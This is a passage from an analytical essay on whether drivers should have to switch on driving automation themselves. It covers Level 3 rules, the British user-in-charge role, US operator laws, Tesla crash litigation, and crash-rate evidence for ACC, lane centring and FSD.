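*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3. An active system must perform the whole driving task, obey traffic rules, and avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes this in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* as handing over control to the vehicle.

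Under paragraph 6.2.3 of Regulation 157, a Level 3 system may become active "only upon a deliberate action by the driver". This is stricter than Regulation 171, because the system can't wait in standby and take over when the road improves.

The driver must also be in the seat, belted and available to take over, and the system must have passed a self-check. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather and other surroundings must allow the system to operate, whereas a Level 2 system only needs to have detected no problem with them.

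The system must also stay off if its data recorder isn't working, even when the driver presses the button. The recorder lets investigators establish what exchanges took place between the system and the driver, which matters a great deal once responsibility can shift from one to the other.

Switching off needs similar care, because it returns the driving to a person who may have been watching a film. The United Nations requires protection against accidental switch-off, for instance through a double press, and the car must make sure the driver has control of the steering. These requirements would address the kind of accidental disengagement that NHTSA found with Autopilot.

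When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop the car. At the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. So the driver's one remaining duty is to stay available and respond.

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022, shows when it is available, and the driver starts it by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The driver can then do something else, such as watch a film on the car's own screen. The car must stop the film when it issues a transition demand.

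### Britain's "user-in-charge"

Regulation 157 governs how manufacturers build the car, and leaves the rules for drivers to national law. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal role for a person in this position, the "user-in-charge". Someone has this role if three things are true:

- The vehicle has a self-driving feature that the government has authorised for use with a person in charge.
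- The feature is engaged.
- The person is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it.

A user-in-charge is not guilty of offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds while the person in the driver's seat is reading, that person is not guilty of speeding. For most other purposes the person still counts as the driver. The protection does not cover unpaid tolls or the driver's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge could still face prosecution.

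The protection also ends if the car has signalled the person to take over and the time allowed has run out, with an exception for certain vehicle failures. After taking over, the person has to drive as well as a careful and competent driver reasonably could in the circumstances. If they do, they are not to blame for the consequences of what the car did earlier.

The definition does not require the user-in-charge to have switched the feature on. If a passenger pressed the button, the person in the driver's seat would still be the user-in-charge. Who caused the feature to engage matters mainly in one exception, which covers tampering. A user-in-charge loses the protection if they deliberately interfere with the vehicle's equipment to make the feature run outside its authorised places or circumstances, or if they know that somebody else has done so.

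The authorisation of each feature could still require a button press. According to *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the barristers' group 39 Essex Chambers, the authorisation must specify how the feature is engaged and disengaged. Requiring a button press there would be sensible, since people who rely on the protection in a criminal court have to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

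These sections were not in force when Parliament passed the Act. The government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027, according to Carrilho on the website Net Zero Compare.

### Florida and California

In 2012, Florida adopted a definition of "operator" much closer to the one the third argument depends on. Under the text in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), a person was the operator of a vehicle in autonomous mode "when the person causes the vehicle's autonomous technology to engage", whether or not they were in it. Someone who sent out an empty car from home would have been its operator, but so would a passenger who pressed the button while another person sat in the driver's seat.

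Florida replaced this rule in 2019. Under the current text, in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), "the automated driving system, when engaged, shall be deemed to be the operator". The law also allows fully autonomous vehicles to run without a licensed human operator. In a company's fleet of driverless taxis, it isn't obvious who causes the technology to engage on a given trip, and the new rule removes the need to identify that person.

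Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code, as reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 38750*, defines the operator as the person "seated in the driver's seat" or, if no one is in that seat, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A 2024 bill, in LegiScan's *CA AB1777*, restates this definition, and the California DMV uses nearly the same words in a draft regulation.

| Law | Who counts as the operator or driver | Does it matter who switched the system on? |
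|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2012 | The person who causes the technology to engage | Yes |
| Florida, 2019 | The automated driving system, when engaged | No |
| California | The person in the driver's seat | Only if that seat is empty |
| Britain, 2024 | The user-in-charge, with protection from blame for how the car drives | Only where someone has tampered with the vehicle |

None of these rules covers ordinary partial automation. California expressly excludes ACC, lane keeping assistance and similar systems that can't drive without a person's active control or monitoring. For the cars most people can buy, the ordinary law on driving and defective products determines who is responsible, as two American cases show.

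### The Gardena prosecution

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, went through a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, but did not charge Tesla. News reports widely described the case as the first US felony prosecution of a driver who was using a common partial automation system. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

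Prosecutors did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents. They did not need to, because a driver who lets a car run a red light at 74 mph has driven very badly whether or not lane centring was on. Their case therefore did not depend on Riad having accepted responsibility by switching Autopilot on.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide the blame for a crash. The leading case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on and disputed before the trial.

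George McGee had switched on Autopilot in his Model S, and it limited the car to 45 mph on that road. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no warning of them and did not brake. It went through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

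McGee accepted responsibility from the start. He testified that he had known Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that it was his job to see a stop sign and react to it. He also said that if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

But the plaintiffs said McGee also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. They said that in three months of owning the car he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He would often pull over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and resume Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash. The plaintiffs pointed out that Tesla had recorded all this without significantly restricting his use of the system.

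Tesla also had good arguments. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay its third, about $43 million (Michigan Public, 2025). McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs (Fortune, 2025). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. That total can obscure the jury's finding that the driver was mostly responsible.

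Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. It also told the court that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The judge refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

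In July, Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court refused, the states wanted it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, as Tesla wants.

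The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla continued to blame the driver's recklessness.

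Juries don't explain their percentages, so nobody can say how much switching Autopilot on counted against McGee. He had switched it on deliberately and many times, but the jury did not hold him responsible for everything that followed.

### Is a button press consent?

Consent means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. Tesla had given McGee several chances to find out. Drivers had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen while parked before first using it, and each time they engaged it, the car displayed a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel. They could also read in the manual, on the same touchscreen, that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads.

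The two sides disputed whether McGee had read the manual. Its warnings appeared unambiguous to the judge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025), but the plaintiffs argued that the warnings were too hard to access. McGee got his ideas about Autopilot partly from the car's information and probably from online videos, including one of people driving without their hands on the wheel.

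Tesla had also stated in a commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, and he did not think that Elon Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. Still, the commercial undercut Tesla's own warnings, as did the company's later claims about FSD in bad weather.

So the objection is right about the system's limits. McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road but, if the plaintiffs are correct, didn't understand what the car would do. The objection is less convincing as a defence of looking away, because a driver doesn't need to understand radar or software to know that they have to watch the road, and McGee said he did know.

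He also could not consent on behalf of the two people beside the Tahoe. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides* as the first of these cases with a third-party victim. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. A driver's choice may weaken their own claim against the manufacturer, but it is hard to see why it should reduce what the manufacturer owes to a pedestrian.

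### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

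If she is right, the button makes matters worse, because the company can argue that the driver accepted the risk by pressing it. The same complaint could be made about UNECE's introduction to Regulation 171 where it relies on drivers to make up for manoeuvres that may break traffic rules.

McGee is not a good example of her point, because he had 11 seconds to see the junction and brake. But his crash could easily have been one. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert and no stated cause. At 62 mph the car travels 46 metres in that time, while even hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 55 metres to stop it. If that alert had been an attentive driver's first sign of trouble, it would have been absurd to blame them for the crash, even though they had switched Autopilot on.

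This suggests that blame should depend mostly on how much a driver could have done, which we can't judge from whether they pressed a button. A driver who had plenty of time but never looked up is at fault even if the system came on by itself, while a driver who had no time is not at fault even if they switched it on.

The driver's choice to switch the system on still matters when it is careless. The driver at Delray Beach engaged Autopilot on an unsuitable road, and McGee used Autosteer on a two-lane country road against the manual's instructions. A company can fairly criticise a driver for that, though it then has to explain why the car allowed it. If the system had switched on automatically, the driver could not be blamed for that choice.

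### Would responsibility be less clear without it?

Defenders of the button can accept most of this and still argue that removing it would make things worse. After a crash, the driver would say they never asked the car to steer, and the manufacturer would say the driver was behind the wheel and should have been watching.

The button adds little evidence of what the system was doing, because the car's log can record when a system engages, whatever caused it. Access to the log is a bigger problem. According to Michigan Public, Tesla repeatedly denied having certain data in *Benavides* until the plaintiffs' forensic expert found it. McGee had engaged Autopilot deliberately, but even with the data, experts for the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had turned off its speed control and the emergency braking.

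A log is much less useful for showing what the driver knew. A driver who pressed the button would find it difficult to claim they had no idea the car might steer. If the car switched the system on by itself, that claim could easily be true, and a court would have to work out whether the driver had noticed a chime or a symbol. The reply is right about this, but the uncertainty would mostly make it harder to blame the driver, and a manufacturer that wanted to avoid the dispute could keep the button.

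At Level 3, the case for requiring a deliberate act is much stronger, because a mistake about who is driving can leave nobody driving. If a British driver wrongly believes that an authorised feature has engaged and picks up a book, nobody is controlling the car, and the driver has no legal protection because they never became the user-in-charge. Requiring the driver to press a button and wait for a clear confirmation makes this mistake less likely, although someone who presses it without waiting could still make it. A car could offer to take over without being asked, but the driver would still need a way to accept before letting go. A robotaxi passenger doesn't need one, because they weren't driving.

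## Would it be safer to have it on by default?

Carmakers leave automatic emergency braking on by default because it prevents crashes. If ACC and lane centring also prevent crashes, then a motorway trip is more dangerous than it needs to be whenever the driver forgets or doesn't bother to switch them on, so the car should start them by itself. This is the most serious argument against leaving it to the driver, because fewer deaths would outweigh a little mode confusion and some extra legal disputes.

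Having partial automation on by default would be safer only if it prevented crashes that the emergency systems in the same car would not. Whether it does is surprisingly hard to test.

### How much there is to gain

Drivers leave these systems off much of the time. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for IIHS, brings together figures on how much they are used. In a field trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version, and individual drivers ranged from 0.2% to 65%. GM owners who used Super Cruise had it on for 40% of the motorway miles where it was available, but nobody ever used it in 28% of the cars that had it. A system that started by itself could therefore cover several times as many miles.

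It could prevent far fewer crashes than this suggests. According to Cicchino, only 6% of the crashes American police recorded in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways, which are the crashes an ordinary Level 2 system might prevent. Suppose automatic engagement raised use on those roads from 20% of miles to 100%, and the system prevented a third of these crashes whenever it was on. The total number of crashes would fall by 0.8 × 6% ÷ 3, or 1.6%.

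A fall of 1.6% would still be worth having in a country as large as the United States. The 6% figure is also for crashes rather than deaths, and it isn't an upper limit for a system like FSD, which also works on city streets.

### Insurance claims and police reports

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, studies insurance claims. In an early bulletin, HLDI found signs that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centring to ACC, was preventing crashes. It did not find this benefit in its 2021 update.

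In the 2021 results, summarised by IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and neither ACC nor ProPILOT reduced the figure further. Among BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, those with emergency braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those with both emergency braking and ACC had 25% fewer. Adding lane centring made no significant difference.

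ACC's apparent benefit in the BMW result may have come from better emergency braking, which Cicchino found on the same cars. Their braking system used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at any speed, while the version on cars without ACC worked only up to 35 mph. The claims don't show whether ACC or the better braking prevented the crashes, so Cicchino left BMW's rear-end crashes out of her own study.

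Insurance claims are also a weak measure because they include many dents from car parks, and HLDI's data don't show the type of road or whether the system was on. Cicchino therefore used police reports on the same models from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only cars that ran into the vehicle ahead or left their lane unintentionally, and estimated the miles driven from odometer readings. She adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and gender.

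To separate the effect of partial automation from that of emergency braking, she compared cars that had both with cars that had only emergency braking. Rogues with emergency braking alone had 0.51 times the motorway rear-end crash rate of Rogues with neither, and those that also had ProPILOT had 0.38 times that rate. The rate for ProPILOT cars was therefore about 26% lower than for cars with emergency braking alone (0.38 / 0.51 ≈ 0.74).

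Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use ProPILOT there, and at those speeds it steers only when following another car. If ProPILOT was preventing the crashes, the difference should have shrunk or disappeared.

| Crashes of Rogues with ProPILOT, compared with Rogues with emergency systems alone | Ratio of crash rates | 95% confidence interval |
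|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, motorways | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| Rear-end, slow roads | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.80 |
| Lane departure, motorways | 0.75 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| Lane departure, slow roads | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Lane departure, motorways in the dark | 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.94 |

The difference was larger on the slow roads, which suggests that something else about the cars or their owners was responsible. Headlights are one possible explanation, since Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones, and the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive differently.

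Figures on how often drivers use these systems support the same conclusion. If Nissan's drivers had ProPILOT on for 20% of their motorway miles, and those miles were as risky as the rest, even a perfect system could have prevented only 20% of their crashes. If they had it on for 40%, a 26% fall in crashes would have required the system to prevent about two thirds of the crashes that would otherwise have happened while it was on.

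But by the same arithmetic, a real benefit could easily go unnoticed. If a system halved the crash rate whenever it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their miles, it would lower the overall rate by only 10%. For BMW's lane departures on motorways, Cicchino found a ratio of 0.89, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.17. That means anything from about a third fewer crashes to about a sixth more, so the study could not have ruled out a 10% improvement.

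The slow-road check is also imperfect because, as Cicchino acknowledges, odometer readings don't show which roads people drove on. Suppose owners of ordinary Rogues did 30% of their driving on motorways and owners with ProPILOT did 40%. The true motorway ratio for rear-end crashes would then be 0.74 × 30/40, or about 0.56, and the benefit on slow roads would be smaller than it looks. Nobody knows whether the two groups differed in this way.

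These were also early systems, and newer ones may do better. Cicchino cites a 2022 comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk. HLDI's latest study, in IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), covers Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Cars with the most basic package, which had emergency braking alone, had 13% fewer property damage claims, and those with the largest package had 39% fewer. The largest package included ACC, but also emergency braking that detects pedestrians and a version that works in reverse, which brought the most noticeable gains. The study therefore can't show how much ACC contributed.

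In 2024, IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". In July 2026 he was more favorable, saying that the systems "can also have a positive safety benefit" but that IIHS still worried about distraction, according to WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026).

### Tesla's crash rates

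Tesla has the information that Cicchino lacked, because its cars record whether the system was on. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance website 金融界, reports Tesla's latest American figures. Teslas on FSD had one major collision for every 5.5 million miles, while those that people drove manually, with active safety features such as emergency braking, had one for every 2.2 million. For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million miles and 717,000.

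Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application for European approval, defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint goes off. In a minor collision, no such restraint goes off, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. This rule is sensible because it would include a crash like George McGee's, in which Autopilot shut itself off just before the impact.

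The American totals are large enough that chance is not a serious problem. Tesla had recorded 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles on FSD by the time it updated its figures in early 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. It is harder to tell whether the two groups of miles are alike.

They clearly differ in road type. The next table combines the North American mileages and daily collision averages that Tesla published for January to October 2025.

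| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles on FSD | Major collisions per million manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

In the bottom row, manual driving appears about 2.5 times as dangerous as FSD, partly because people use FSD disproportionately on highways, where everybody crashes less. If manual drivers had covered the same distance on the same mix of roads as FSD, at their usual crash rate on each type of road, they would have had about 750 major collisions, compared with about 380 on FSD. Adjusting for road type therefore reduces the factor from 2.5 to 2.0, which is still a large difference.

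Tesla says that its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which could influence when drivers choose FSD. It describes the results as "observational associations", not causal estimates. This caution is appropriate, but most of the company's public claims lack it.

The collision rates also do not account for the driver's age. If a family's teenager always drives manually and the parents use FSD, the teenager's crashes make FSD look safer. Car age could matter too, because the FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, one of Tesla's more recent computers, while the manual group appears to include older cars with older emergency braking.

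Another Tesla study controls for car age by comparing only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. It found 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes on FSD, and 528 in 106 million manual ones. The rate was about 99% lower on FSD, compared with the roughly 50% reduction that Tesla reports for minor collisions in general. FSD may be especially good at changing lanes, but drivers may also make the awkward, last-minute changes themselves, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

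A safety figure for "FSD" also describes a computer and a person working together. If the driver takes over and prevents a crash, no crash is counted against FSD. That is a fair way to measure how safe the system is for people who use it willingly, but it is much less informative about someone who doesn't know they are supposed to be supervising.

The comparison with the average American driver is weaker still. According to Electrek, Tesla says that driver has one major collision per 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look about eight times safer. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* reports that a presentation for Swedish officials included a similar claim, that FSD was more than seven times safer. Reuters found that Tesla compared crashes serious enough to set off an airbag with a national rate that included much milder ones.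 The average American vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla.

Tesla says it derives the national rate from a government sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, because these come closest to its own definition. But a car may need towing even if no airbag went off, and the sample also counts the other vehicles in the crash. Tesla uses the proportions from its own manually driven cars to split the national rate between highways and other roads. It also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the average driver look safer than they are. So the errors don't all favour Tesla, but a factor of eight calculated from such mixed data is weak evidence.

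The European figures compare Teslas driven on FSD with Teslas driven manually. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the counts for five countries up to 24 August 2026: 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres on FSD, and 627 in 1,296 million kilometres of manual driving. Tesla reports this as 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometre on FSD. Adjusting for road type, as in the American example, lowers the figure to about 3.4. Because there were only 12 collisions on FSD, the 95% range for that adjusted figure is roughly 2 to 6.5 from chance alone. In July, with about two thirds of the distance, Tesla's unadjusted figure was 5.2.

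Comparing automated cars fairly with human drivers takes a lot of work. For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes involving Level 4 cars and considered whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that only 22% definitely or possibly would have been reported. After this adjustment, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

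Tesla's critics can make the same mistake in the other direction. Electrek says Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles, roughly four times the human rate in similar conditions. Federal crash reports like these include many minor bumps, so the comparison needs the same scrutiny before anyone relies on it. Neither robotaxi result is much evidence about Level 2 systems.

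### What drivers do with the help

Crash records are imprecise, so researchers also look at how people drive with the systems on. ACC has an advantage because ISO doesn't allow it to follow at less than 0.8 seconds, as impatient drivers often do. In euroFOT, a large European field trial that finished in 2012, drivers' average time gap on motorways was about 16% longer with ACC and collision warning. Cicchino lists other studies that found less tailgating, fewer lane changes and less hard braking with ACC. A later study, from 2023, found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise than when driving manually or with ACC alone, in similar conditions.

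ACC also holds any speed the driver sets, even one above the limit. IIHS researchers led by Samuel Monfort followed 40 drivers around Boston and found that they were 24% more likely to speed on motorways when ACC or lane centring was on. Where the limit was 55 mph, they drove about 1 mph faster on average than they did manually. IIHS estimated that this difference alone would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, which could offset some of the benefit of the longer gaps.

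A car that started the system by itself would also have to choose the speed. It could choose the speed limit, but Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected limit to match the surrounding traffic. Tesla supported the request with a study of 708 occasions on which FSD had done this. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding vehicles.

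The bigger worry is that ACC may make drivers less attentive. In a 2004 experiment, Christina Rudin-Brown and Heather Parker had 18 people drive on a test track with and without ACC. With ACC, the drivers got more done on a distracting side task but were slower to respond to the brake lights ahead. Their trust in ACC rose with use and didn't fall even after it failed.

Inattention can also grow over weeks. IIHS and MIT researchers lent 20 people cars for a month, some with ACC alone and some with Volvo's Pilot Assist as well. By the end, the Pilot Assist drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. Once they were used to the lane centring, they were over 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. This was a small study with an older car,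 but its results count against automatic engagement, which would give all drivers more time to get used to the system.

Tesla disputes that its system makes drivers less attentive. On highways, its cabin cameras detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles on FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. Tesla also examined 513 million lane changes that FSD made in late 2025 and found that only 2.5% happened within seven seconds after a warning about the driver's attention.

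The fatigue result may arise because supervising tires people less than steering does. Tired drivers may also avoid FSD, though one might expect the opposite. Of the 513 million lane changes, 2.5% is about 13 million in two months, and the absence of a warning doesn't prove that a driver was paying attention.

Tesla also reports that drivers checked their surroundings more often before lane changes on FSD than before manual ones (92% against 91% for moves to the left, and 92% against 81% for moves to the right). But the cars were from Tesla's engineering fleet, and Tesla trains the fleet's drivers to watch the system. A glance at the car's screen also counted as a check. Tesla says it found consistent results with untrained people on demonstration drives, but they presumably knew they were in a demonstration.

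### Bainbridge's irony

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why attention might get worse as the technology improves. The paper was about industrial plants, where designers had automated the routine work and left the operators to deal with whatever went wrong. More reliable automation leaves operators less prepared for a failure, because they lose the skill to run the plant well by hand when they rarely do it, and because people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens.

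In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the road safety researcher Phil Koopman applies this to a car that stops at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will either be ready to brake at every one or give up on the feature. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anybody will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. The following invented figures show how this loss of readiness can make an improved system more dangerous.

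| How often the car fails to stop | Share of failures that the driver misses | Stop signs run per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 10 |

In the second row, the car is a hundred times better than in the first, but it runs three times as many stop signs. In the third, nobody is watching, but the car is good enough that it hardly matters. The irony is therefore no reason to stop improving the systems. The danger is greatest while they are good enough for people to stop watching but not good enough to manage alone.

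It is unclear where today's systems fall in this table. If FSD halves serious crashes, inattention hasn't wiped out its advantages for the people who use it now. But Tesla also says that between 2024 and 2025, FSD's collision rate rose slightly on highways and fell on other roads. Tesla notes that highway mileage grew a lot, but more miles don't explain a higher rate per mile. Drivers may have relaxed too much on highways, where FSD is most familiar, but the rise could also be chance, because the 2024 rate is based on only 288 million highway miles.

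Koopman proposes monitoring that keeps drivers attentive and stops them from using the system if they aren't. That might also work for a system that starts by itself, but the monitoring would have to be good enough for people who never intended to supervise it.

### The drivers who never press the button

If FSD accounted for the whole difference Tesla reports on each type of road, it would have prevented roughly 6,100 of the about 12,700 major collisions that manual drivers with active safety features had in North America in those ten months of 2025. Anyone who opposes automatic engagement has to take that possibility seriously, because relying on drivers to remember to switch FSD on would then allow thousands of major collisions.

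But automatic engagement would add the drivers and situations that the current figures leave out. People who use FSD today have sought it out, and they usually choose when to start it. Cicchino notes that drivers also use these systems less on sharper bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road. A system that started by itself would either steer through more of those bends or stay off there. If it stayed off, it would prevent fewer crashes than its extra mileage suggests.

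The new users wouldn't necessarily do worse. A driver about to look at a phone might be better off if the car were already steering, and the most careless drivers may benefit most. But a driver who expects the car to steer might pick up the phone more often. Some people would also turn the system off. According to Cicchino, only about half of drivers keep lane departure prevention on, even in cars that remember the setting, and that system intervenes far less than lane centring does.

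Nobody has shown that ordinary ACC with lane centring is beneficial enough to justify having it on by default. The studies are too weak to rule out a modest benefit, and they don't show that the systems cause more crashes overall, so they don't justify removing the option for drivers who like to use it. Tesla's figures are better evidence that FSD helps its current users, perhaps a good deal, but they make a stronger case for testing automatic engagement than for introducing it.

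A manufacturer could run the test by randomly choosing half of its willing owners and having their cars start the system automatically on suitable roads, while the rest still switched it on themselves. It would then compare the two groups' crashes over all their miles on those roads, including miles when drivers had switched the system off. At Tesla's manual highway rate, detecting a 10% reduction in major collisions would take about 13 billion miles in total, slightly more than Tesla recorded on North American highways in those ten months. Counting minor collisions as well would shorten the trial. Because only willing owners would take part, the trial still wouldn't include people who would refuse the system if asked.

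## Emergency systems that act without being asked

Adaptive cruise control starts only when the driver switches it on, but the same car may brake at full force in an emergency without the driver's request. Emergency braking takes control from a driver who may not understand what is happening, yet hardly anybody thinks drivers should have to switch it on first.

Three systems of this kind are common:

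- Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line.
- Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a crash is close and the driver hasn't braked, or hasn't braked hard enough.
- Lane-departure correction steers the car back when it drifts over a lane marking without the indicator on.

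The European Union's General Safety Regulation requires emergency braking and lane-departure correction to be on each time the driver starts the car, and drivers must go through several steps to turn either of them off. By contrast, Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 partial automation system to be off at each start.

### Why they have no SAE level

SAE International leaves these systems out of its levels of driving automation because a momentary intervention "does not change or eliminate the role of the driver". A driver with emergency braking still has to steer, brake and watch the road. Switching on lane centring does change the driver's role, from steering to supervising the steering.

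SAE International distinguishes between features that only inform or warn the driver, features that automate part or all of the driving on a sustained basis, and features that intervene briefly to avoid a crash, such as emergency braking. It assigns automation levels only to the sustained kind. In a driverless car, emergency braking is not a separate feature, because braking for hazards is part of the driving the system already does.

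This explains why emergency braking has no level, but not why it may act without permission. That also requires assuming that a driver's agreement matters only when the driver's job changes. The assumption is plausible, since the best moral reason for asking first was that supervising is a hard job to give someone who hasn't agreed to it. But the argument then depends heavily on the word "momentary", and emergency systems also differ from ACC in other ways that could justify letting them act without permission.

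### Brevity, override and urgency

Short duration alone doesn't distinguish an emergency intervention from driving automation. Emergency braking from 30 m/s (108 km/h) to a standstill takes more than four seconds at 7 m/s². The driver at Delray Beach had Autopilot on for only about ten seconds, but that was not an emergency intervention.

How often a system acts matters more. Most drivers go a long time without needing emergency braking, so they can't plan their driving around it. Lane-departure correction is less clear-cut. Each correction is brief, but a driver could let the car drift from one marking to the other and rely on the system to steer it back every time. The corrections would then amount to crude automatic steering, and the driver's job would have changed. To discourage this, UN Regulation 79 requires the car to sound a warning from the second correction onward within any three-minute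 period if the driver isn't steering.

Being able to override a system reduces the harm from its mistakes, but ease of override doesn't explain why some systems may start by themselves either. A driver can overpower lane centring with a modest pull on the wheel, yet the driver still has to switch it on. Emergency braking starts by itself, although it is harder to override in practice because it may be over before a startled driver has decided what to do.

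The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, pointed out that if a human must always be in control, a car is not allowed to brake by itself. Governments later amended the convention to accept driver assistance that meets the UN's vehicle rules, or that the driver can override or switch off.

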